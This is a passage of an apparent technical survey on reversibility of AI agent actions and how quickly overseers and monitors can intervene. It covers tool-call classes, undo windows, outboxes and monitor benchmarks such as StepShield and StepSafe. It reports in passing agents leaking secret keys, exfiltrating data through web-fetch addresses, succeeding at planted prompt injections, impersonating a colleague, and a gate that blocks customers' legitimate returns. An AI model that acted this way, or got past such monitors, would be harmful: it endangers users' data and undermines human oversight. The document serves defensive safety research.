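The restart method can measure how long overseers have to intervene if the tester changes what happens after each restart. The tester stops the agent instead of letting it continue, then runs the procedure overseers would use in a real incident, with the same access rights and tools. The trial succeeds if the procedure removes the harm without damaging anything else, whether or not the agent's task gets done. The deadline for intervening is the last saved state from which the procedure reliably works.

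Shaik and Venkataraman do something similar for simulated robots. Their "reset oracle" saves the simulator's state, runs recovery routines designed for that type of task, and then restores the saved state exactly. They label a state irreversible if the oracle finds no way to recover, and otherwise record the minimum number of steps recovery takes. Dokme and colleagues are more careful and call an error unfixable only when they can prove it.

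One of Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments shows why the time left to intervene matters as much as detection. A robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. In a difficult version of the task, a detector predicted falls with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cube still fell in 95 per cent of runs, with or without a safety system that acted on the detector's warnings. A system with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable did no better, because the cube was already sliding towards the edge at the start and the arm couldn't get in front of it.

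For software agents, the tester also has to control the clock, because restoring a saved state can bring back a backup that would have expired by then. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 13:00, the only backup expires at 14:00, and restoring the table takes 20 minutes. Trials that move the simulated clock forward would show that recovery works if it starts by 13:40 and fails if it starts later. The 13:40 deadline already allows for the 20-minute repair, so the time required shouldn't include it again.

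A tester can restore the saved state from the moment an alarm goes off, let the agent continue for the 40 seconds a reviewer needs, and then start the recovery. Because the agent's behavior varies randomly, repeating this 24 times shows how often it makes recovery impossible while the reviewer is still working. The repetitions have to differ, because a recovery script that does the same thing from the same saved state will give the same result 24 times, which is no more informative than one trial.

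Binary search would reduce the number of trials. For a run of 100 steps, it would test seven states, which at 24 trials each makes 168 trials. But the search works only if recovery never becomes possible again after it has become impossible. A nightly backup might make recovery possible again, or the agent might repair its own mistake. Even in Shen and colleagues' study, the chance of success rose again during two runs by more than random variation would explain.

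### Effects outside the sandbox

All these methods require the tester to restore the whole environment before each attempt. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that restoring an agent's saved state does not generally restore payment systems, mailboxes or other remote services. The tester can return an agent to the step before it sent an email, but the recipient still has the message. Repeating the experiment 24 times could send 24 emails. The attempts would not be independent either, because a bank that has refunded a payment may refuse to do so again.

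Testers can replace the outside services with simulated ones, as Dokme and colleagues' environments do. The result then depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the ways a real company can help with recovery. For example, testers using a simulation built from Railway's documentation at the time would have placed the point of no return for PocketOS's database at the moment of deletion, because the simulation would have left out Railway's disaster backups.

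A simulation can also make an action look easier to reverse than it is. A simulated mail server might let the tester delete a message from the recipient's inbox, but a real recipient may already have read it. For actions like these, a deployer needs evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the provider's written commitments or a recovery drill on real accounts.

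## Classifying tool calls by whether they can be undone

Testing recovery from saved states can take hundreds of trials, so a deployer can't do it before every tool call. A quicker approach is to rate calls in advance by what it would take to undo them, and let the agent make only the easily undone ones without asking. Waghmare and Sufi built such a scheme and tested parts of it.

### Five classes

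The scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
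| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or compensates for it | Never act without authorization |

R1 requires the three conditions described earlier: a full record of the old state, the authority to restore it and no exposure to outsiders. A record alone isn't enough, since someone who can read an old value in an audit log may have no right to restore it. R2 allows a small lasting difference. For example, creating a certain kind of table in the database system SQLite and then dropping it leaves an empty internal table behind.

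A call takes the class of its most severe effect, assuming it works as requested. The classes don't measure time, so R3 covers both a repair that takes a colleague five minutes and one that takes another company three days. The undo window is an optional field in a tool's record. To calculate a time margin, a deployer would need to record both the deadline and the repair time.

### From tool to class

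Many agents use outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called a server offers the agent a set of tools. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that classifies each tool by its broadest effect, with rules that can lower the class for narrower uses. For example, a tool that can run any database command might start at R4 and drop to R0 for a query that only reads. Such a rule has to recognise a specific safe form, because a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something.

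A tool that isn't in the registry gets R4 unless its developer has labelled its behaviour and the deployer trusts those labels. In that case, the tool gets R0 if it is labelled read-only. Otherwise it gets R4 if it interacts with outside systems, R3 if it is destructive and R1 if neither applies. Waghmare and Sufi compared the label-based classes with the registry classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed, including ten tools that were labelled read-only but classed as R4 in the registry.

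A deployer can lower a call's class to R1 by first saving whatever the call will change. The deployer must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. The call can run at the lower class only after confirmation that the copy exists, and the undo window ends when the copy expires. If saving fails, the original class applies. A copy of a private file can't lower the class of a payment, a change of access rights or a message to an outsider.

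Whether a tool call can be undone sometimes depends on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three.

### What the tests measured

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. Of these tools, 115 are R4, which is 21 per cent of the total and 57 per cent of the 203 that change anything. These figures count the tools available, not how often agents use them. The classes are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

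Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and gave ratings for 148.

| Registry class | Tools in registry | Tools rated in review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

The overall match of 75 out of 148 measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody knows which set of ratings is correct, and Sufi, a co-author of the scheme, approved ratings proposed by an AI for 139 of the tools. The sample also includes every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74 per cent.

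The R1 result matters most because R1 is the highest class in which the agent may change something without approval. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might notice a change and who would have to reverse it. A deployer would need to settle both questions for its own systems before relying on an R1 label.

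Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to see where a gate based on the classes would have paused for approval. In 949 of the runs, the test designers had planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link the success to a specific action in 29. The gate would have paused at that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule of pausing before every write would have done so in 18.

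The other 11 depended on how the gate treats calls that could send data out. Once an agent has read any data, the gate raises such a call to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes web fetches, since an agent can hide a secret in the address it requests. When the replay treated web fetches as ordinary reads, the gate also covered only 18 of the 29.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. At 40 seconds per request, a reviewer would need about 21 hours to answer them all. Of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have needed no approval. Saving copies first would have removed only one request from the runs without an attack and 14 from the runs with an attack.

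The 29 out of 29 coverage figure isn't a detection rate either, because it leaves out 18 successful attacks and the researchers had to decide which class each recorded tool belonged to. The replay didn't pause any calls, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have refused the harmful call or what the agent would have tried next.

### Restoring a file can erase someone else's work

The three conditions for exact restoration don't protect what other people do after the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by saving a copy of a text file, letting an agent's tool edit the file, and sometimes adding a later edit by a colleague. They tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

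| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

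Databases and Git have the same problem. In one test, the agent's tool created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Dropping the table restored the database to its exact original state but destroyed the colleague's row. Git records a project's history as a series of commits, and the documented way to undo a commit removes whichever one is latest. When a colleague committed after the agent, this command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

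A recovery program can avoid this by checking whether anything has changed since the agent acted, and stopping if it has. A person then has to separate the two sets of changes, which takes more time. A 30-day undo window can therefore be misleading for a shared document, because the simple repair may be available only until a colleague starts typing a minute later. The tests made the edits one after another, so they don't show what happens when someone edits a file while it is being restored.

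### Searching for a way back

Instead of relying on a fixed label, a program can look for the calls that would reverse the one the agent proposes. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that does this. A person first writes down how the tools in a system relate to one another, using five relations:

- one tool exactly reverses another
- a tool is reversible only under a stated condition
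- one tool compensates for another, with some loss
- a tool uses something up for good
- a tool has an effect outside the system.

Before a call runs, the gate works backwards through these relations, checks any conditions against the current records and assembles a candidate sequence of reversing steps. A reversible step scores w, the author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. A compensating step scores w multiplied by (1 − loss), and the last two relations score 0. The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

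$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent tries to make a booking that it could later cancel for a fee, and the author's confidence in that entry is 0.95. With a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the gate allows the booking. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the gate blocks the booking.

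The score depends only on the weakest step, so it doesn't reflect how long the reversal takes. A reversal that needs ten calls over two days can score the same as one that needs a single call.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the shop tasks, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked 150 of its attempts to process returns, which customers may have been entitled to request.

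Even where scores rose, the search may have contributed little. In a separate test on the airline tasks, a version with no usable reversals, which blocked almost every change, raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gate never carries out the reversing sequences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they work.

### What the way back costs

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure the total cost of a reversal instead of scoring its weakest step. In their example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to get the item back into its cart. Each action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the total is 12. The model treats these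 as two possible outcomes of placing the order, but in a real shop an order starts out unshipped and ships later, so the purchase becomes harder to undo even if the agent does nothing more.

Undoing an action can take much more effort in the worst case than in the best case. In the example, the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, so the agent may have to search repeatedly. It will eventually succeed if each possible outcome keeps occurring, but there is no limit on the effort this could take. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking for human approval when the effort of undoing an action has no acceptable upper limit. If a deployer measured effort in minutes, that limit would be the longest possible repair time, which could be included directly in the time required.

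Many actions may have no such limit. Of 1,871 actions in a set of planning benchmarks, Canonaco and colleagues found a possible way to undo 900, but a finite worst-case cost of doing so for only 383. For another 506, the agent would certainly be able to undo the action eventually, but the method found no limit on the cost. The method searches only part of each problem, so it may have missed a limit for some of these actions.

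### Scoring a task before it starts

*Revisable by Design* defines a reversibility ratio for a whole task, which a deployer can calculate before the agent starts:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible}}{\text{all tools available for the task}}$$

An agent with every tool in Waghmare and Sufi's registry would have a ratio of 0.68, counting R0 and R1. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a run of n actions can be expected to include at least (1 − ρ)n that are costly or impossible to reverse. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools rather than calls. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for payments has a ratio of 0.9, so the formula predicts at least 10 payments in 100 actions, but the agent might make none or 50. The ratio is better suited to comparing sets of tools, such as an agent's tools with and without the payment tool.

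The paper also tests a repair rule for when users change their instructions during a run. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed, goes back to just before it, and reverses or compensates for what followed. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as restarting the task, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Overseers could use the same rule after an incident to keep the sound work done before the mistake.

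### Saved copies

Engineers can also give overseers more time to intervene. Saved copies and delayed deletion let overseers undo an action for a limited time afterward, and an outbox delays an action before it takes effect.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the affected file, setting or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. This works only for things the system controls, and the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside that control, such as sending email. *Planarian* (2026) extends recovery to remote services. It saves the agent's local files and records its position in the sequence of remote calls. To go back, it runs a compensating action for each later remote call, starting with the most recent, then restores the files. If an agent created a calendar event and then invited guests, the system would withdraw the invitations before deleting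 the event. This works only if each remote call being undone has a compensating action and that action succeeds.

The newest copy may not be the right one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved document and later saves a revision that fails a required check. A program that automatically restores the latest copy would bring back the rejected revision. The time needed to restore a document should therefore include choosing the right copy, unless the system records which copies passed their checks.

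Restoring the agent's own state is often not enough to recover from a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after being restored. In a run from another dataset, an agent that couldn't find a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner" in the company's chat system. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

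Recovery features are also uncommon in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data immediately but keeps it for a set period. Google and Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, offer windows ranging from seconds to weeks. The table includes Gmail's cancellation period for comparison, although it comes before Gmail sends the message.

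| Action | Time to reverse it | What the window doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message in Gmail | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as the sender chooses | A message that has left |
| Moving a Gmail message to the trash | 30 days | A message deleted permanently |
| Deleting a storage volume at Railway | 48 hours | Apparently, a volume that the customer wiped instead |

A recovery window protects data only if the agent can't end it early, for example by emptying the trash. To prevent this, a deployer has to deny the agent permission to make such calls or require approval for them.

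### Outboxes

An outbox holds messages, payments and other outgoing actions until a check releases them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines an outbox with a shadow copy of the agent's files. The agent reads and edits the shadow copy, while the real files stay unchanged. When the agent finishes, the system checks the whole task at once. If the task passes, the system applies the changes to the real files and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards both.

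Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message could reveal the key. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon and other defences on 45 tasks in which the agent would break a policy. Defences modelled on existing products and research stopped 14 violations before they took effect and detected another five afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. However, they designed the tasks around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so it may miss others.

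The time an outbox gives overseers depends on what triggers the release. If an automatic check releases a message as soon as the task passes, a person who reads it a minute later is too late to stop it. If the message waits for a person's approval, overseers have until it goes out or the delay causes harm.

Some actions can't wait in the outbox because the agent needs a response to finish its task, such as a supplier's answer to a question. After release, the system can only record what it sent and help with compensation. If it crashes during the release, it may have no record of whether a payment went through, and trying again could pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials. Cordon doesn't resend an action after a crash unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

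### When reversible calls remove the way back

Whether a call is reversible also depends on what the agent has already done. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, defines reversibility relative to a set of states. An action can be reversible from every state in the set but irreversible from a state outside it. Each call an agent makes can move the system out of the set of states for which the next call was assessed.

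Suppose a company has a customer table and one backup. An agent can undo the deletion of either one by copying the data back from the other. If it deletes both, the data is gone. A gate that looks up each call in a fixed list would allow both deletions, because each is reversible on its own.

A sequence of tool calls can also shorten an undo window without closing it. Suppose the company keeps deleted tables for 30 days, and overseers need two days to notice a wrong deletion and restore the table, which leaves a margin of 28 days. If the agent first reduces the retention period to one day to save storage costs, the margin is minus one day. Anyone with access can change the setting back, but that won't recover a table that has already expired.

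Existing gates only partly handle such sequences. Waghmare and Sufi's gate tracks what the agent has done in a session, but the rule they tested concerns reading data and then sending it out. POLAR rebuilds its record of the system at each turn, so it could block the second deletion if someone had written "a backup exists" as a condition for deleting the table. But if the agent proposed both deletions together, the tested version would check that condition before either had run, when the backup still existed. Cordon would hold both deletions until the end of the task and could judge them together, but its policy would have to require that at least one copy survive.

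A gate would need two checks to catch an agent deleting both a table and its backup in either order. If the agent deletes the backup first, the gate has to classify the table deletion based on the state at that point, when no backup exists. If the agent deletes the table first, the gate has to record that the backup is now the only way to restore it, and treat deleting the backup as irreversible. The second check would also cover changes to any credential or retention setting needed to undo an earlier action.

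## Benchmarks that score when a monitor raises the alarm

Gates that judge one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several, so a deployer may also use a monitor that follows the whole run. Researchers usually test how accurately monitors tell harmful runs from harmless ones, which doesn't show whether the alarm left time to act. *StepShield*, a benchmark from January 2026, scores when the alarm comes. StepSafe's developers, who released their monitor in October, went further and marked the last step at which blocking the agent would still have prevented the harm.

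### Why accuracy hides timing

Accuracy is the share of runs that a monitor classifies correctly, and each run counts once, however late the alarm. *StepShield* includes a proof that accuracy does not measure timing. Suppose every run in a test is harmful from its first step. One monitor flags each run at step 1, and another at the last step. Both are 100 per cent accurate, but the second lets almost the whole run go ahead. Recall, the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags at any point, has the same weakness.

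*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows this in practice with language models that get stuck repeating themselves. A stuck model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit, so a rule that fires only at the limit separated stuck responses from healthy ones almost perfectly but never gave warning. The paper also ranked 27 detectors that read one model's internal activity, once by a standard classification score and once by how much they flagged of the 256 tokens (word fragments) just before the repetition began. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would mean they were identical.

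### Scoring the first alarm

*StepShield* collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from deployed agents, security databases and incident reports, then used GPT-4o and Claude 3 to write 9,429 coding-agent trajectories of 3 to 20 steps each. For each harmful trajectory, the prompt specified the violation, such as copying secret keys to an outside address, and the step where it should begin. Each monitor judges a trajectory one step at a time, before each step would execute, and only its first alarm counts.

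Let r be the first harmful step and d the step at which the monitor raises the alarm. The Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is the share of flagged harmful runs in which the alarm comes at the first harmful step or within the next k steps:

$$\text{EIR}_k = \frac{\#\{\text{flagged harmful runs with } r \le d \le r+k\}}{\#\{\text{flagged harmful runs}\}}$$

The researchers normally set k to 3. An alarm before step r earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The Intervention Gap is the average of d − r over the flagged harmful runs, so a negative gap means that the monitor tends to fire too soon. Tokens Saved measures how much of the harmful part of a run an alarm would prevent:

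$$\text{Tokens Saved} = \text{average of } \frac{\sum_{i=d}^{n} w_i}{\sum_{i=r}^{n} w_i}$$

Here w is the number of tokens in a step and n is the last step. The average covers only runs in which the alarm came at or after the first harmful step.

The main test had 108 harmful and 108 clean runs, based on incident patterns not used to develop the monitors. In the table, the share caught in time is the share flagged multiplied by the Early Intervention Rate.

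| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | EIR, k = 3 | Harmful runs caught in time | Clean runs flagged | Intervention Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 0.23 | 20% | 78% | −5.0 steps |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24% | 0.08 | 2% | 25% | −5.3 steps |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 0.89 | 85% | 6% | −0.4 steps |
| Text patterns, then language model if unsure | 76% | 0.40 | 30% | 44% | −2.7 steps |

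The monitor based on text patterns has high recall, at 86 per cent, but its Early Intervention Rate of 0.23 is no better than the 0.24 reported for an alarm at a random step. It caught only about 20 per cent of the harmful runs in time, or roughly 21 of 108. Most of its alarms came before the violation, when a harmless command happened to match a pattern. It still scored 79 per cent on Tokens Saved because that measure leaves out all premature alarms.

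The language model did far better, and two others, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also caught about 85 per cent in time. But these results depend heavily on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged only 62 per cent of harmful runs, with an Early Intervention Rate of 0.59, so it caught about 37 per cent in time. It also flagged 36 per cent of clean runs, while the text patterns flagged 19 per cent. The researchers trust the smaller set more because the clean runs in the larger one came from the same templates they used to develop the patterns. That may explain the change in false alarms, but not why GPT-4.1-mini missed so many more harmful runs.

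### What can happen in three steps

The researchers chose a three-step window because they consider it typical of the time a person or an automatic switch needs to halt an agent after an alert. They cite work on intrusion detection from 2000 and on software verification from 2009, both of which predate language-model agents. The window is also the wrong interval for this purpose, because it runs from the violation to the alarm and excludes the time needed to respond.

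Steps also vary widely in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In a typical step, the model wrote for 4.9 seconds and its tools ran for 0.1 seconds, so three such steps take about 15 seconds. A few very long steps raised the average to 28 seconds, or 85 seconds for three steps. In one step in a hundred, tool use alone took more than 3.2 minutes. In the Hugging Face intrusion, actions came every 22 seconds on average, so three took just over a minute. A monitor with a good Early Intervention Rate could therefore leave the violation unreported for a few seconds or for several minutes.

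If the first harmful step deletes a database, an alarm at the next step is too late, even if it comes only a few seconds later, but it gets the same credit as one that blocked the deletion. This matters little for GPT-4.1-mini's result on the smaller test set, where its median alarm came at the first harmful step. On the larger set, its Early Intervention Rate was 0.34 with a one-step window and 0.59 with a three-step window, so at least 42 per cent of the alarms that counted as early with the three-step window came two or three steps after the first harmful step.

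### Marking the last preventable step

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, address this by marking three points in each harmful run:

- the first visible sign, where the agent's actions first reveal the risk
- the violation, which is the first step that breaks the policy
- the last preventable step, which is the latest one at which blocking the agent still prevents the harm.

All three can fall on the same step. StepSafe checks each step before it executes, so the last preventable step is normally the one that would do the irreversible damage. The monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. During training, the reward for each choice depends on where the run has got to:

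| Point in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, if the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking scores highest while an answer could still show that the action is authorized or steer the agent away from harm. Once the agent is about to break the policy, stopping scores higher than asking. At the last preventable step, asking receives the same penalty as doing nothing.

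In training, the monitor goes through each recorded run eight times, and each choice is compared only with its other choices at the same step. Missing a violation at step 6 therefore doesn't lead to a penalty for correctly continuing at step 2. Gu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that only distinguished intervening from not intervening. The share of harmful runs in which the monitor's first stop came exactly at the violation was 26.5 per cent with that reward and 30.7 per cent with the staged reward.

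The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of StepSafe were tested on 4,033 runs from five existing benchmarks. The strongest earlier open monitor was *StepGuard* (2026), which also judges each step before it executes. In the table, a harm counts as prevented if the monitor intervened at or before the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Harms not prevented | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 21.7% | 25.2% |
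| StepSafe, 4 billion | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| *StepGuard* | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 75.6% | 51.3% |

The smaller StepSafe beats the earlier open monitor on both measures. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, prevents about as many harms as the larger StepSafe with fewer than half the false alarms. ShieldAgent prevents the most harms, but it also flags about two-thirds of safe runs.

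Timing made less difference here than in the tests with text patterns. For 12 of the 14 monitors that Gu and colleagues compared, the share of harmful runs flagged in time was within 2.3 percentage points of the share flagged at all. The main exception was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which flagged 43.7 per cent of harmful runs but only 24.4 per cent in time. The runs were short, with few steps before the harm, so the monitors could not differ much in timing.

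Gu and colleagues count an intervention as timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step earlier. They count anything sooner as early, because it may interrupt harmless work. This definition suits a monitor that blocks the agent automatically. *StepGuard* takes about 0.6 seconds per check, so the agent can wait for it. If the monitor only alerts a person while the agent keeps working, an alarm at the last preventable step is too late.

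The deadline also depends on what overseers can do. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted a simulated robot from saved points in 66 failed runs. When the robot just carried on, only 14 of the runs contained a point from which it had at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34, though in other settings the movement made success less likely. StepSafe's labels cover blocking the agent but not repairing the damage. They therefore measure the margin before execution, and an undo window could give overseers more time.

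### One run scored both ways

Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report for an outside partner, and company policy forbids moving customers' addresses off the company's systems. The agent spends the first three steps reading sales figures. At step 4 it adds the addresses to the export file, although the report doesn't need them. It formats the file at step 5 and uploads it at step 6 to an outside storage account that only the company can open. It checks the upload at step 7, emails the partner a working link at step 8, and spends steps 9 and 10 tidying up.

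The first visible sign is step 4, the violation is step 6, and the last preventable step is step 8. For the Early Intervention Rate, the first harmful step is step 6 and the window runs to step 9. The table assumes all steps have the same number of tokens.

| Monitor stops the agent at | Early Intervention Rate | Gap | Tokens Saved | StepSafe's reward for stopping | Disclosure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
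| Step 3 | No credit | −3 | Not counted | −1 | Yes |
| Step 4 | No credit | −2 | Not counted | +0.5 | Yes |
| Step 6 | Credit | 0 | 100% | +1 | Yes |
| Step 8 | Credit | +2 | 60% | +1 | Yes |
| Step 9 | Credit | +3 | 40% | None | No |
| Step 10 | No credit | +4 | 20% | None | No |

The two systems differ most at steps 4 and 9. Stopping at step 4 is justified and prevents the disclosure, but it earns no credit towards the Early Intervention Rate. Stopping at step 9 earns full credit, although the partner already has the link. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts only alarms raised before the first hazardous step. If that is step 6, it counts an alarm at step 5 but not one at step 6, while the Early Intervention Rate does the opposite.

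Stopping at step 3 is a lucky guess. StepSafe's training penalises it, but the test score still counts the harm as prevented. A monitor that stopped every run at step 1 would get the same credit and lose points only on safe runs, so the share of harms prevented means little without the false-alarm rate.

Neither system measures time in seconds. The earliest justified alarm comes four steps before the email, which leaves 20 seconds if each step takes 5 seconds and 112 seconds if each takes 28. If the agent doesn't wait, a reviewer who needs 40 seconds would act in time only in the second case.

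### The cost of earlier alarms

A monitor that needs less evidence raises the alarm sooner but is wrong more often. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the classical mathematics of this trade-off to false statements in a model's output. In the classical theory, a monitor adds up evidence at each step and raises the alarm when the total crosses a threshold. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

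$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

where α is the false-alarm rate per step and D is the average evidence that each step provides once the problem has begun. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent doubles the delay. For false statements, the paper puts the minimum at about 1.3 tokens with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A short delay like this may be harmless in a text, but an agent can do irreversible damage in a single step.

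Developers can adjust this trade-off. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing before the first sign from 1 to 1.25, the share of safe runs that the smaller StepSafe flagged fell from 20.0 to 15.7 per cent, but the share of harms it failed to prevent rose from 27.6 to 32.4 per cent.

Showing a monitor more of a run doesn't necessarily help. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that saw three steps at a time detected 57.9 per cent of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 47.1 per cent. Seeing more of the run made it more likely to flag safe and unsafe runs alike. A statistical model of how runs drift towards violations detected 94.7 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8 per cent, and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. *PrefixGuard* (2026) predicts whether a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. Increasing that number gave earlier warnings but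 didn't consistently catch more failures.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In the main *StepShield* test set, 8.1 per cent of runs are harmful. At that rate, GPT-4.1-mini would raise about 77 correct alarms and 51 false ones in 1,000 runs, based on its results from the smaller set. The text patterns would raise about 70 correct alarms and 715 false ones. At 40 seconds each, reviewing the false alarms would take 34 minutes for GPT-4.1-mini and almost eight hours for the text patterns. If a real alarm has to wait behind false ones, the wait also adds to the time required. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, even GPT-4.1-mini would raise almost 60 false alarms for each correct one.

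Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of error costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate a break-even false-alarm rate, above which it would be cheaper never to intervene. For a monitor that catches every failure, it has the form

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{cost saved by stopping a failing run}}{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}$$

where p is the share of runs that fail. In their simulations, stopping a failing robot saved only the rest of a hopeless attempt, while a false alarm meant starting again. Even a perfect detector could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Standard scores for detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the monitors did better than never intervening.

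A higher false-alarm rate can be acceptable when the harm is irreversible. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 is harmful, and preventing that harm is worth 100 false alarms. The break-even false-alarm rate is then about 10 per cent, or 8.5 per cent for a monitor that catches 85 per cent of harms in time. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of 5.6 per cent on the smaller test set would be acceptable.

A more sensitive detector raises the alarm earlier but also raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison of timing has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. De Negri and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that at most 5 per cent of healthy responses in separate calibration data trigger it, then compare its timing with that of random alarms set to the same limit. For two of the three language models they studied, the median first alarm still came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began.

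### Generated runs and model-written labels

Language models wrote the runs in *StepShield* in full, including the results of the commands, and no agent carried them out. The researchers acknowledge that the runs look cleaner than real logs. A violation that a prompt places at step 7 may also be easier to spot than one that develops from a long misunderstanding. The main text describes an expert review of every run, but according to the appendix, the researchers reviewed only those that an automatic check had flagged and a 20 per cent sample of the rest.

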